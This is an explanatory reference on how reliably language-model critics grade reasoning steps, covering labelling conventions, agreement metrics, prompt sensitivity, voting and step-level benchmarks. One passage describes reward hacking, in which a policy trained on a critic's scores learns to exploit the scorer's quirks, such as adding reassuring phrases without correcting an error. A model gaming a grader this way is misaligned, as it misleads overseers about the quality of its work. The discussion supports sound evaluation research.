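# How reliably language models grade reasoning steps, and how context and rubrics change their scores

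## Step critics and how their scores are checked

Language models answer hard questions by writing out intermediate work, called a *reasoning trace*, before they give an answer, and other language models now grade that work. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), divides an attempt into a query (the question plus any documents that come with it), the trace, and the final answer. A *step* is one unit of the trace. In a mathematical solution, a step is usually a paragraph. For an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a command line, a step is one action and the observation that comes back. The agent's *trajectory* is the full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations on one task. A *critic*, which many papers call a "judge", is a language model prompted or trained to judge another model's reasoning.

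The practice is only a few years old. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school problems. The two gave similar final-answer error rates, but models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone made reasoning mistakes in at least 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 3.8% for the best step-supervised method. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a large set of human labels on the steps of model-written solutions, which developers have since used to train step scorers.

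It is not always clear where one reasoning step ends and the next begins. A common rule is to split solutions at blank lines, but models differ in how often they insert them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions were split into fragments, while others had several inferences in one paragraph. For *PROCESSBENCH*, they had a language model re-split every solution and discarded those whose final answer changed. Human experts then marked the first wrong step in 3,400 mathematical solutions.

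### A worked example

One small problem serves for the whole reference. Three pens at $4 each and a $5 book are on sale at 10% off. What is the total? A model writes:

1. The pens cost 3 × 4 = 12.
2. With the book, that makes 12 + 5 = 18.
3. The discount is 10% of 18, which is 1.80.
4. The total is 18 − 1.80 = 16.20.

The right answer is 15.30, because 12 + 5 is 17 and 10% of 17 is 1.70. The error is in step 2, which gives 18 instead of 17. Steps 3 and 4 add no new errors (10% of 18 is 1.80), but they use the incorrect 18.

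Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) distinguish native errors from accumulation errors in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. A *native error* is a step that is wrong in itself, through a miscalculation or a bad inference. An *accumulation error* is a step that is valid in itself but has at least one wrong premise. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. Step 2 is a native error. Step 3 has step 2 as its premise, and step 4 has steps 2 and 3, so both are accumulation errors.

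Some researchers label steps differently. Uesato and colleagues counted every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect. Zheng and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error because they considered the correctness of later steps debatable.

| Labelling convention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | correct | native error | accumulation error | accumulation error |
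| Uesato and colleagues | correct | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Zheng and colleagues | no error | first error | no label | no label |

A critic that passes step 3 because its arithmetic is correct is therefore wrong under the convention of Uesato and colleagues and half right under the convention of Mukherjee and colleagues. *PROCESSBENCH* does not grade critics on this point.

### Why score steps when the answer can be checked

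An answer check catches the error here because 16.20 doesn't match the answer key's 15.30. But if the model had made a second error in step 4 and written 15.30, the check would have passed the solution despite both errors.

Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. Those solutions came from open models of 2024. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 physics solutions from newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. One question was whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is put on the bridge. The model wrongly based its answer, "down", on a fall in amplitude, but the answer was correct because the added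 mass also lowers the frequency.

That case is rarer than the count of 24 suggests, though. Only two of the 24 had a fault in the argument that carried the answer. The rest were errors in abandoned or repaired lines of work, false side remarks, and numerical slips too small to change the result. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) points the same way: in the traces of reasoning models, most wrong steps never feed into the final answer, so step validity is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Outside mathematics, Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, labelled steps by whether the source documents support them, and 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still ended in the right answer. (They chose traces on which several critics had disagreed, so this is not a rate for ordinary traces.)

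Scoring steps is also useful for reasons unrelated to lucky answers. Some work, such as a proof or an explanation for a student, has no answer to look up. A monitor meant to halt an agent mid-run has to act before there is an outcome. And when a long run fails, the failure alone doesn't show where the mistake was, which anyone who wants to restart the run from before the mistake needs to know. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that averaged 61 steps per run.

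In training, a single pass or fail at the end of a long trace gives a model little feedback, and step scores can add more. Pham and colleagues report that adding step-level signals to reinforcement learning raised both task accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists a second use, at answer time, when the scores help a system choose among many sampled solutions.

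### Prompted critics and process reward models

Broadly, a *process reward model* is any model that gives feedback on each step. In practice, as Lee and Hockenmaier note, the term means a language model with a small extra output layer, trained on labelled steps to output a number for each one. A prompted critic is a general-purpose model instructed to assess the steps, and it usually writes out its assessment before the verdict. On the pens problem, a process reward model might output 0.97 for step 1 and 0.08 for step 2, without giving a reason. A prompted critic would write that 12 + 5 is 17 and return "step 2".

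The meaning of a step critic's score depends on its training labels. Human labels record whether a step is correct. Because they are expensive, some developers generate labels automatically by having a model continue from the step many times and counting how often it reaches the right final answer. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step's correctness *validity* and its contribution to reaching the right answer *utility*. A step can easily have one without the other. For example, "there are four items in the basket" would be a valid step in the pens solution but would not help solve the problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still be worse than both human annotation and the judgements of language models, though keeping only labels on which methods agree makes them more reliable.

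The boundary between reward models and prompted judges has blurred. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) separates discriminative reward models, which output a score directly, from generative ones, which write a critique and derive the score from it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classifies prompted judges as generative reward models.

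### What a verdict looks like

Verdicts come in four common forms. The most compact is the index of the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues count from zero, so the right output for the pens solution is 1, and −1 means every step is correct. Shen and colleagues use the same form for agent runs, with a special value for "no mistake".

A critic can also return a label for every step. *GRACE* labels each step "faithful" or "unfaithful" and gives an error category and a written explanation for each unfaithful one. These labels keep information that an index leaves out, but they require deciding how to label steps 3 and 4.

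A third form is a number on a scale, such as a process reward model's step score or the 0-to-100 confidence that Yeadon and colleagues requested for each whole solution. Someone has to pick a threshold to turn the number into a flag, and changing that threshold makes the same model a stricter or more lenient critic.

Finally, the critic may work through a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and mark each item as met or not met. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), which grades coding agents against a user's requirements, adds a third option, "unresolved", for when the evidence is inconclusive. Developers also usually use rubric verdicts when they turn a critic's output into a training reward.

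### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Benchmarks for step critics contain two kinds of solution, fully correct ones and faulty ones. Accuracy on the correct solutions is the share for which the critic reports no error. Accuracy on the faulty ones is the share for which it names the first wrong step exactly, so a flag in the wrong place counts as a miss. Zheng and colleagues combine the two accuracies, *a* and *b*, in their harmonic mean, which they call F1:

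F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

For a critic with 0.9 on correct solutions and 0.5 on faulty ones, F1 is 0.9 / 1.4, or 0.64. The ordinary average would be 0.70. The harmonic mean stays nearer the lower figure, which matters because many critics lean heavily one way. On the grade-school problems, one small model from 2024 scored 100% on correct solutions and 15.5% on faulty ones, for an F1 of 26.8%; another managed 6.2% and 44.4%, for 10.9%. The first passed nearly everything and the second rejected nearly everything. (Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is a different number.)

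The *false-alarm rate* is the share of error-free items that the critic flags. For whole solutions, it is one minus the accuracy on correct solutions. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In the physics study, which counted any flag on a faulty solution as a detection even if it was on the wrong step, DeepSeek's V4 Flash model caught 97.2% of the faulty solutions but also flagged 92.2% of the clean ones. Yeadon and colleagues therefore report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed. V4 Flash scores 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

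False alarms also add up when a critic judges one step at a time and a single flag is enough to reject the whole trace. If a critic wrongly flags 5% of good steps and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over 10 good steps and about 96% over 61. Real mistakes are surely not independent, and strong critics can do far better. Anthropic's Fable 5, judging step by step, passed 96.7% of the clean physics solutions.

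When there is no trusted label to compare with, researchers compare critics with each other, or a critic with itself. *Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two verdicts match. It flatters critics that rarely flag anything. Suppose two critics each grade the same 100 steps, each flags 10, and they have 5 flags in common:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 |
| A passes | 5 | 85 |

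They agree on 90 steps out of 100. But two critics that each flagged 10 steps at random would also agree on most of them: both would flag a given step with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 0.82 in all. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the observed agreement P<sub>o</sub> rises above this chance agreement P<sub>e</sub>, as a fraction of the most it could rise:

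κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The kappa of 0.44 describes the table better than the 90% raw agreement does, because both critics flagged only 5 of the 15 steps that at least one of them flagged.

A low kappa can have different causes. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two classifiers labelled whole reasoning traces as faithful or unfaithful. On one group of 2,034 cases, they agreed 56.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. The second classifier labelled 883 cases unfaithful that the first labelled faithful, and the reverse happened in only 2 cases, so the classifiers differed mostly in *strictness*, the overall tendency to reject.

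Kappa can also be low because flagged steps are rare. If the two critics above flagged only 2 steps each, with none in common, they would agree on 96% of the steps and have a kappa of −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared critics with human labels on coding agents' boundary violations. For some kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred, kappa was zero or below despite high raw agreement. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using kappa to choose a critic whenever true labels exist, because it measures consistency between raters rather than correctness.

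### Repeatable, right, and still right after training

A critic's consistency does not show that its verdicts are right. Shen and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra three times on each of 20 agent trajectories, and it named the same step every time on 19 of them. It also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. Some of those runs may have contained a real mistake that the agent later repaired, but repeatability alone cannot show whether they did. In *PersonaCodeBench*, the critic's three votes on a requirement split in 9 of 36 decisions for one coding agent and 6 of 73 for another. *PersonaCodeBench* presents these as rates of consistency, not of agreement with human ground truth.

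Checking a critic requires reference labels, which are hard for people to produce. In the pilot for the physics study, six annotators marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, mostly because too few experts could agree. Studies also define errors differently. A missing justification can count as an error in *PROCESSBENCH*, whereas Yeadon and colleagues counted an omitted derivation only if something false followed. Labelling steps by whether a given text supports them seems easier, as the human annotators of *GRACE* agreed with a kappa of 0.82.

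A critic that scores solutions consistently and correctly in tests may not stay accurate when it is used to train a model, because the test solutions weren't written to raise its scores. During training, the model, called the *policy*, is rewarded for whatever raises the critic's score, including features that the critic scores too highly. If a critic tended to pass sums that came with the words "checking this again", a policy could learn to add those words without correcting the sum. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy optimized directly on the scores of process reward models can exploit systematic quirks in the scorer without reasoning any better.

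## Agreement between repeated runs and between critics

A critic can be consistent in three ways. It can repeat its verdict when it grades the same work again, keep its verdict when someone rewords the prompt, or agree with another critic. Researchers can measure all three without paying people to label the work.

A critic can score perfectly on all three consistency checks and still be wrong about the pens solution, which gives 12 + 5 as 18 and so makes the total 90 cents too high. Suppose the critic checks multiplications carefully but never checks sums. It will report "no error" on every run, however the prompt is worded, and a second critic that also skips sums will agree.

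Some real critics come close to this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), Llama-3-8B, a small open model, scored 300 whole responses from 0 to 100, three times each. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses. Nine people scored the same responses and agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The critic's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with theirs and were 23 points too high on average. Llama-3-8B is old and weak by current standards, so the gap may well be smaller for newer critics. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), which grades agent runs, an 8-billion-parameter critic did even worse. It gave only 15 distinct explanations across 400 verdicts and could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

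### Repeating the same prompt

A language model normally picks each next word at random from a weighted list, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much the picks can vary. Running the same prompt twice can therefore produce different verdicts. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured how often this happens when critics grade whole texts. They had three open models each grade the same material three times with identical settings.

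Their measure is *Krippendorff's alpha*, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters. On a rating scale, it can also treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one:

alpha = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

Here D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers interpret the scale the same way as kappa's and conventionally look for a value of at least 0.8.

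When the critics judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article, a yes-or-no question, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. They were less consistent between runs when choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, with alphas of 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen3 made the same choice all three times in only 61.3% of cases. When the critics rated summaries from 1 to 5, two of the three repeated their coherence scores far better than their fluency scores. Running the critics up to ten times gave much the same alphas, so three runs seem to be enough to measure how consistent they are.

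These figures have no human baseline, because nobody asked people to grade the same conversation twice. Different people's grades of the conversations agreed at an alpha of 0.48. The critics were all open models, but Lee, Hong and Thorne (2025), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, also tested proprietary models and found that strong ones are not necessarily consistent across repeated runs or across scoring scales.

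The obvious way to make repeated runs agree is to turn off random sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that this slightly lowered the balanced accuracy of all three critics, by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, and conclude that greater consistency reduces accuracy. The evidence for this is weak because the losses are no bigger than the ordinary variation between runs. Single runs of the same critics had standard deviations of 2.1, 0.5 and 0.3 points.

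In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a smaller check on reasoning traces. They altered the internal activations of small models to push them towards wrong answers, then had GPT-5-mini classify the resulting reasoning. For each whole trace, GPT-5-mini judged whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The two answers together determined one of four labels. On a second pass over 200 traces, GPT-5-mini repeated its answer to the first question 92.0% of the time and to the second 89.5% of the time. The combined label was identical for 81.5% of traces. Their cross-table gives a kappa of 0.68.

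The combined figure is close to 0.920 × 0.895 = 0.823, the value expected if the two answers changed independently. Longer rubrics make it even less likely that every mark will repeat. With ten yes-or-no items, each repeated 92% of the time, a critic would return an identical set of marks on only 43% of reruns if the items varied independently.

One of the four labels, "sound", means that the premises are true and the conclusion follows. Every trace in this set ended in a wrong answer, so "sound" is always a mistake here. GPT-5-mini gave that label to five traces on the first pass and to two of the same five on the second. Cox and colleagues measure agreement as the share of second-pass labels that match the first pass. By that measure, "sound" scores 100%, the highest of the four labels. Two traces are too few to generalize from, but they show that a critic can repeat an error.

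### Rewording the prompt

Even without random sampling, a critic's scores can change when its instructions change. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, set the temperature to zero for seven critics and made trivial edits to the grading prompts. One version had typos in five words, another had extra line breaks, and a third replaced a few verbs and adjectives with synonyms. The critics graded whole outputs: summaries, dialogue turns, chatbot responses and images.

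The analysis borrows from school testing. A raw exam score mixes up how able the student is and how hard the questions are, and *item response theory* is a family of statistical models that estimates the two separately. Choi and colleagues put the graded output in the student's place and each wording of the prompt in the place of an exam question. The model then gives the probability that an output receives a score of at least *k*:

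P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b<sub>k</sub>*)))

θ (theta) is the quality of the output, and it stays the same whatever the wording. The other two numbers belong to the wording. The threshold *b<sub>k</sub>* is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring *k* or more, and *a* is how sharply the score responds to quality. Suppose an output has θ = 0.5 and *a* is 2. If one wording puts the threshold for a score of 4 at 0, the output has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a synonym moves the threshold to 1, the chance drops to 27%. The output is no worse. The second wording has made the critic stricter.

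After fitting the model, Choi and colleagues compute two figures. The first measures sensitivity to the prompt's wording. For each version of the prompt, they calculate how widely θ varies among outputs that received the same score. They then calculate how much that spread changes between versions, as a fraction of its average, and accept values up to 0.10. The second figure is the share of the variation in θ that reflects differences between outputs rather than uncertainty in the estimates, which they require to be at least 0.7.

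None of the seven critics passed on every criterion, and a good result on one criterion did not reliably predict a good result on another. GPT-4o had a wording sensitivity of 0.05 or 0.06 on the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but 0.29 on their coherence. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.04 on relevance and 0.92 on consistency. Results were worse on images. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.03 on the helpfulness of chatbot responses, but 1.0 or above on all six image criteria.

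More detailed instructions often helped, but less reliably than the study's advice suggests. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue turn sounded, a detailed prompt lowered its sensitivity from 0.28 to 0.10, and also having it reason before scoring lowered its sensitivity to 0.01. The same two changes raised GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.21 and then to 0.47.

The model estimates "quality" (θ) from the critic's own scores, so θ is whatever those scores have in common across the four wordings, which may differ from actual quality. A critic that never checks sums would still pass both tests, so Choi and colleagues compare the estimates with human ratings in a separate stage.

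### Different critics on the same agent runs

Shen and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of critics that grade steps. They gave four OpenAI models the transcripts of 57 runs by a coding agent, 47 failed and 10 successful. Each critic had to name the step with the first mistake or answer "no mistake". On 20 of the runs, each critic answered three times.

| Critic | "No mistake" on failed runs | Successful runs flagged | Median position of flagged step | Same answer in all three passes |
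|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 23% of the way through | 15 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 23% | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 39% | 6 of 20 |
| o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 47% | 5 of 20 |

The two GPT-6 models gave the same answer on repeated runs far more often than the two older models, o3 and GPT-5.5. o3's answers matched in 5 of 20 cases and GPT-5.5's in 6. When the older models changed their answers, the new answer was rarely close to the old one. Counting answers within three steps of each other as matches raises GPT-5.5's total only to 7 and leaves o3's unchanged.

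Agreement between critics of different generations was low. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer on 21 of the 57 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-5.5 on 16 and o3 on 9, and all three matched on 3. These counts are generous because two answers of "no mistake" count as a match. In the published labels for the failed runs, GPT-5.5 and o3 matched on 14, and on six of those both had found no mistake. All three critics matched on only one failed run, where they all answered "no mistake".

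Some of this is noise. A critic that often disagrees with itself will also disagree with others, and Shen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to that. The rest looks like a difference in what the critics take a first mistake to be. In one run, the agent decided at step 24 that a Python security fix explained the bug it was chasing, which was wrong, and at step 35 it edited the code accordingly. Both GPT-6 models flagged step 24. GPT-5.5 and o3 flagged step 35. In another run, the two camps chose steps 7 and 34, again the wrong idea and the edit based on it. (Which of these steps is closer to the point where the run was lost is a separate question, which Shen and colleagues studied by restarting the agent from different steps.)

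The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other on 52 of 57 runs, but this isn't strong evidence that they were right, because both flagged most of the successful runs. On a second, weaker agent, each flagged all 10 successful runs. Mistakes that an agent later repaired don't justify these flags, because the prompt defines an error as something that contributes to a wrong outcome. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 used the same rubric on plain pages that hid the outcome, and each flagged at most one of the first agent's 10 successful runs.

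Shen and colleagues call the two GPT-6 models near-duplicates, and when those models agree, their shared verdict is better counted as one opinion than two. But model names don't show which models will tend to agree. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, matched GPT-5.5 on 24 runs and GPT-6.1 Sol on only 14.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Two critics choosing among dozens of steps seldom pick the same one by chance, so raw agreement on a step number is informative. Raw agreement on yes-or-no verdicts is less informative because chance matches are more common. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression and explain its reasoning. The court's test has four steps: whether there was an interference, whether it was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and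 whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students marked whether each step was present in the model's text.

They disagreed on 11 of 240 steps. Pairs of students agreed 97% of the time, yet kappa (in a version for three raters) was 0.14. As with critics that rarely flag anything, nearly all the verdicts were the same. The reported averages imply that the students marked "absent" only 13 times in 720 judgements, which puts chance agreement at 96.45%:

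κ = (0.9694 − 0.9645) / (1 − 0.9645) = 0.14

Raina and colleagues call the low kappa a known artifact of such lopsided data. That is true, but the low kappa also reflects real disagreement. The 13 "absent" marks were spread over 11 disputed steps, so there was no step that all three students marked absent. The students agreed that the model nearly always covers the test, but not on where it failed to. Anyone who wants a critic to find missing steps needs agreement on which steps are missing.

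In the same study, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 rated how thoroughly each step was argued, from 1 to 5. The three critics agreed with each other (alpha 0.41) far more than the students did (0.09), but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the critics are reliable but not valid, since their ratings share a pattern that doesn't track human judgement.

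The critics may share a bias, but the students' scores may be too inconsistent to tell. Three raters who agree at only 0.09 produce a noisy average. By the usual correction for noisy ratings, even a critic that judged quality perfectly would correlate with that average at only about 0.5.

Raw agreement can rank critics in the wrong order. *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI system for public debate about data centers, had two critics check 185 claims against the retrieved evidence. GPT-4o flagged 7 claims as unsupported and GPT-6 Astra flagged 25. Each claim also had two human labels, and 35 of those 370 labels were flags. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 90.0% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.1%, so raw agreement ranks GPT-4o higher.

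A critic that passed every claim would have agreed with the human labels 90.5% of the time. The reported counts imply that GPT-4o flagged 6 of the 35 claims that humans flagged, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 15. The resulting kappa is low for both critics, at 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for GPT-6 Astra, although GPT-4o had the higher raw agreement. *EJAI* reports results from both critics and treats neither as definitive.

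### What voting can and cannot fix

If verdicts vary, a natural response is to collect several and take the majority. Suppose three critics each make the wrong yes-or-no call on 20% of items, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do. With *e* for the error rate:

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³ = 3 × 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.008 = 0.104

If three critics each misgrade 20% of items and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote lowers the error to 10.4%. Five such critics would lower it to 5.8%. Voting helps less when critics make some of the same mistakes, and not at all when they share all of them. For example, if three critics with the same 20% error rate are all wrong together on 15% of items and err independently on the rest, the vote is wrong on 15.8%.

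Repeated runs of a single critic make an especially weak panel because they share the same blind spots. Taking a majority vote makes the critic's usual answer even more frequent, whether it is right or wrong. If a critic misses the bad sum in the pens solution on 70% of its runs, a majority vote of three runs will miss it 78% of the time.

Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary-checking results offer a way to test this. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to each critic's single-run error rate. These values are only approximate, because balanced accuracy averages two error rates and some summaries are harder than others.

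| Critic | Alpha over three runs | Balanced accuracy, single run | Majority of three runs | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% |

Voting across repeated runs helped every critic, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Llama, the least consistent, got about half of the gain that independent errors would have brought, and Qwen3 got about an eighth. Voting can only correct errors that vary between runs, so we should expect more consistent critics to gain less from it.

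Averaging numerical scores has the same limit. Tiwari's figures for Llama-3-8B already use the mean of its three scores, which is still 23 points too high.

In *trajectory-judge*, a 14-billion-parameter critic ran three times per item, and its misses look systematic. The test added one of four invented sentences to an agent's final reply to a customer. The critic caught one of these, an apology that mentioned a voucher, 8 times out of 8, but it caught the other three only once in 42 tries. More votes would hardly help with misses that regular. The study advises developers to check whether a critic's errors vary between samples before paying for several.

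Panels of different models should do better, as long as the models' judgments differ. By the published labels, a majority vote among GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3 would have failed to identify a mistake in 24 of Shen and colleagues' 47 failed runs. All three models gave different answers on 18 of those runs, and the majority answer was "no mistake" on the other six. Adding GPT-6 Astra would break many of the ties, but mostly by repeating GPT-6.1 Sol's answer, which adds little independent evidence.

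Many errors also remain with larger panels. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied panels of 5 to 17 critics grading whole answers on five benchmarks. The majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. On one set of multiple-choice questions, a panel of 17 was wrong on 23%. Seventeen independent critics would reach that error rate only if each were wrong about 41% of the time, which is close to guessing, so shared errors are the likelier explanation. Ba and colleagues suggest overlapping training data and similar preference training as possible causes.

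A unanimous panel of critics can also disagree with human judgment. On one item from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot answers, every critic preferred the answer that the human had rejected. However, the critics' preferences on this item were unusually sensitive to the order of the two answers.

Ba and colleagues use such signs to estimate, without human labels, which verdicts are risky. Their score combines how divided the panel is, how far each critic departs from what the others' answers predict, and, where the data allow, how much verdicts change when the answer order or the rubric changes. On the multiple-choice questions, the lowest-risk half of the verdicts had an error rate of 6.2%, compared with 23% overall. Most of that reduction comes from uncertainty in the panel's average verdict, since ranking by it alone gives 7.9%. On Chatbot Arena, where there is often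 no clearly right answer, 19.5% of the verdicts in the lowest-risk half differed from the human choice.

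## Accuracy in finding the first wrong step

Step-level benchmarks test critics on solutions in which people have marked the errors. The critic must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. In the pens solution, a critic that names step 3 instead of step 2 gets no credit.

### ProcessBench and later scores

Zheng and colleagues took the problems for *PROCESSBENCH* from four public sets: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (school competitions), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad level). Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Three experts with doctoral-level training marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The experts could consult reference solutions because they hesitated over the harder problems without them. Even so, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark,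 compared with 95.9% of the correct GSM8K ones.

The scores from December 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o1-mini scored an average F1 of 87.9, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5, and GPT-4o 61.9. Critics generally did worse on harder problems, with GPT-4o scoring 79.2 on GSM8K but 53.5 on Omni-MATH. Process reward models scored lower than the best prompted critics. Their training labels seemed to matter a lot, since a 7-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5, while Math-Shepherd, a model of the same size trained on automatic labels, scored 31.5.

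Small models have since passed GPT-4o's score. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, measured 65.9 for Qwen3-8B with the original prompt. Published comparisons for the largest models are out of date. *GPRM* (2026), a November paper on a new process reward model, still lists GPT-4o and o1-mini as its only proprietary critics.

### Hard2Verify

The solutions in *PROCESSBENCH* came from models that now look weak, and stronger models make subtler mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 problems set in ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and 200 remained after filtering, with 1,860 steps in total. More than three quarters of these answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof,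 so a critic can't rely on recognizing the final answer.

Fifty-two annotators graded every step, not just the first wrong one. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63, for a total of more than 500 hours. The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. Under their strict rules, a step that rests on an earlier error is incorrect, so native errors and accumulation errors get the same label. A step is also incorrect if it claims more than the solution has justified. When a proof overlooks a case, no written step contains the mistake, so the annotators assign it to the last step.

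Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted critics and six process reward models on three tasks. The figures are F1 scores for a selection of the 29:

| Critic | Label every step | Tell whether the solution has any wrong step | Name the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
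| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on *PROCESSBENCH*, and Llama 3.3 scored 58.0. The weaker critics failed by accepting nearly every step. GPT-4.1 passed 98.2% of correct steps but caught 14.1% of wrong ones.

The process reward models' F1 of 37.3 at finding the first error is poor, but better than random guessing. Pandit and colleagues describe it as worse than guessing because they assume a guesser would score 50, which is the right baseline for a yes-or-no question but far too high for this one. The solutions average 9.3 steps, so a critic that reported an error half the time, at a random step, would be right on half of the correct solutions and about 5% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of about 10.

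GPT-5's results show how much harder it is to locate an error than to detect one. The published rates imply that 158 of the 200 solutions are faulty and 42 fully correct. When GPT-5 labelled every step, it flagged 148 of the 158, but its first flag fell on the right step in only 107. When the prompt requested only the first wrong step, it got 99. Labelling every step also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on this task from 52.5 to 62.8, though it lowered the scores of several weaker critics. (With only 42 correct solutions, one changed verdict moves a critic's accuracy on them by 2.4 points, so small differences in F1 mean little.)

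### More computation for the critic

Critics labelled steps more accurately when they reasoned for longer. F1 on labelling every step rose from 61.5 at the lowest reasoning effort to 74.6 at the highest for gpt-oss-120B, and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 gained about 12% in relative terms. But taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort runs of gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

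Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking is sequential, so one careful reading works better than many rushed ones. It probably also matters that repeated runs miss some of the same errors. Zhou and colleagues took the majority vote of eight runs of Qwen3-8B on *Hard2Verify*. Voting removed occasional false alarms, raising accuracy on correct solutions from 78.6% to 92.1%, but it barely reduced missed errors, as accuracy on faulty solutions rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%.

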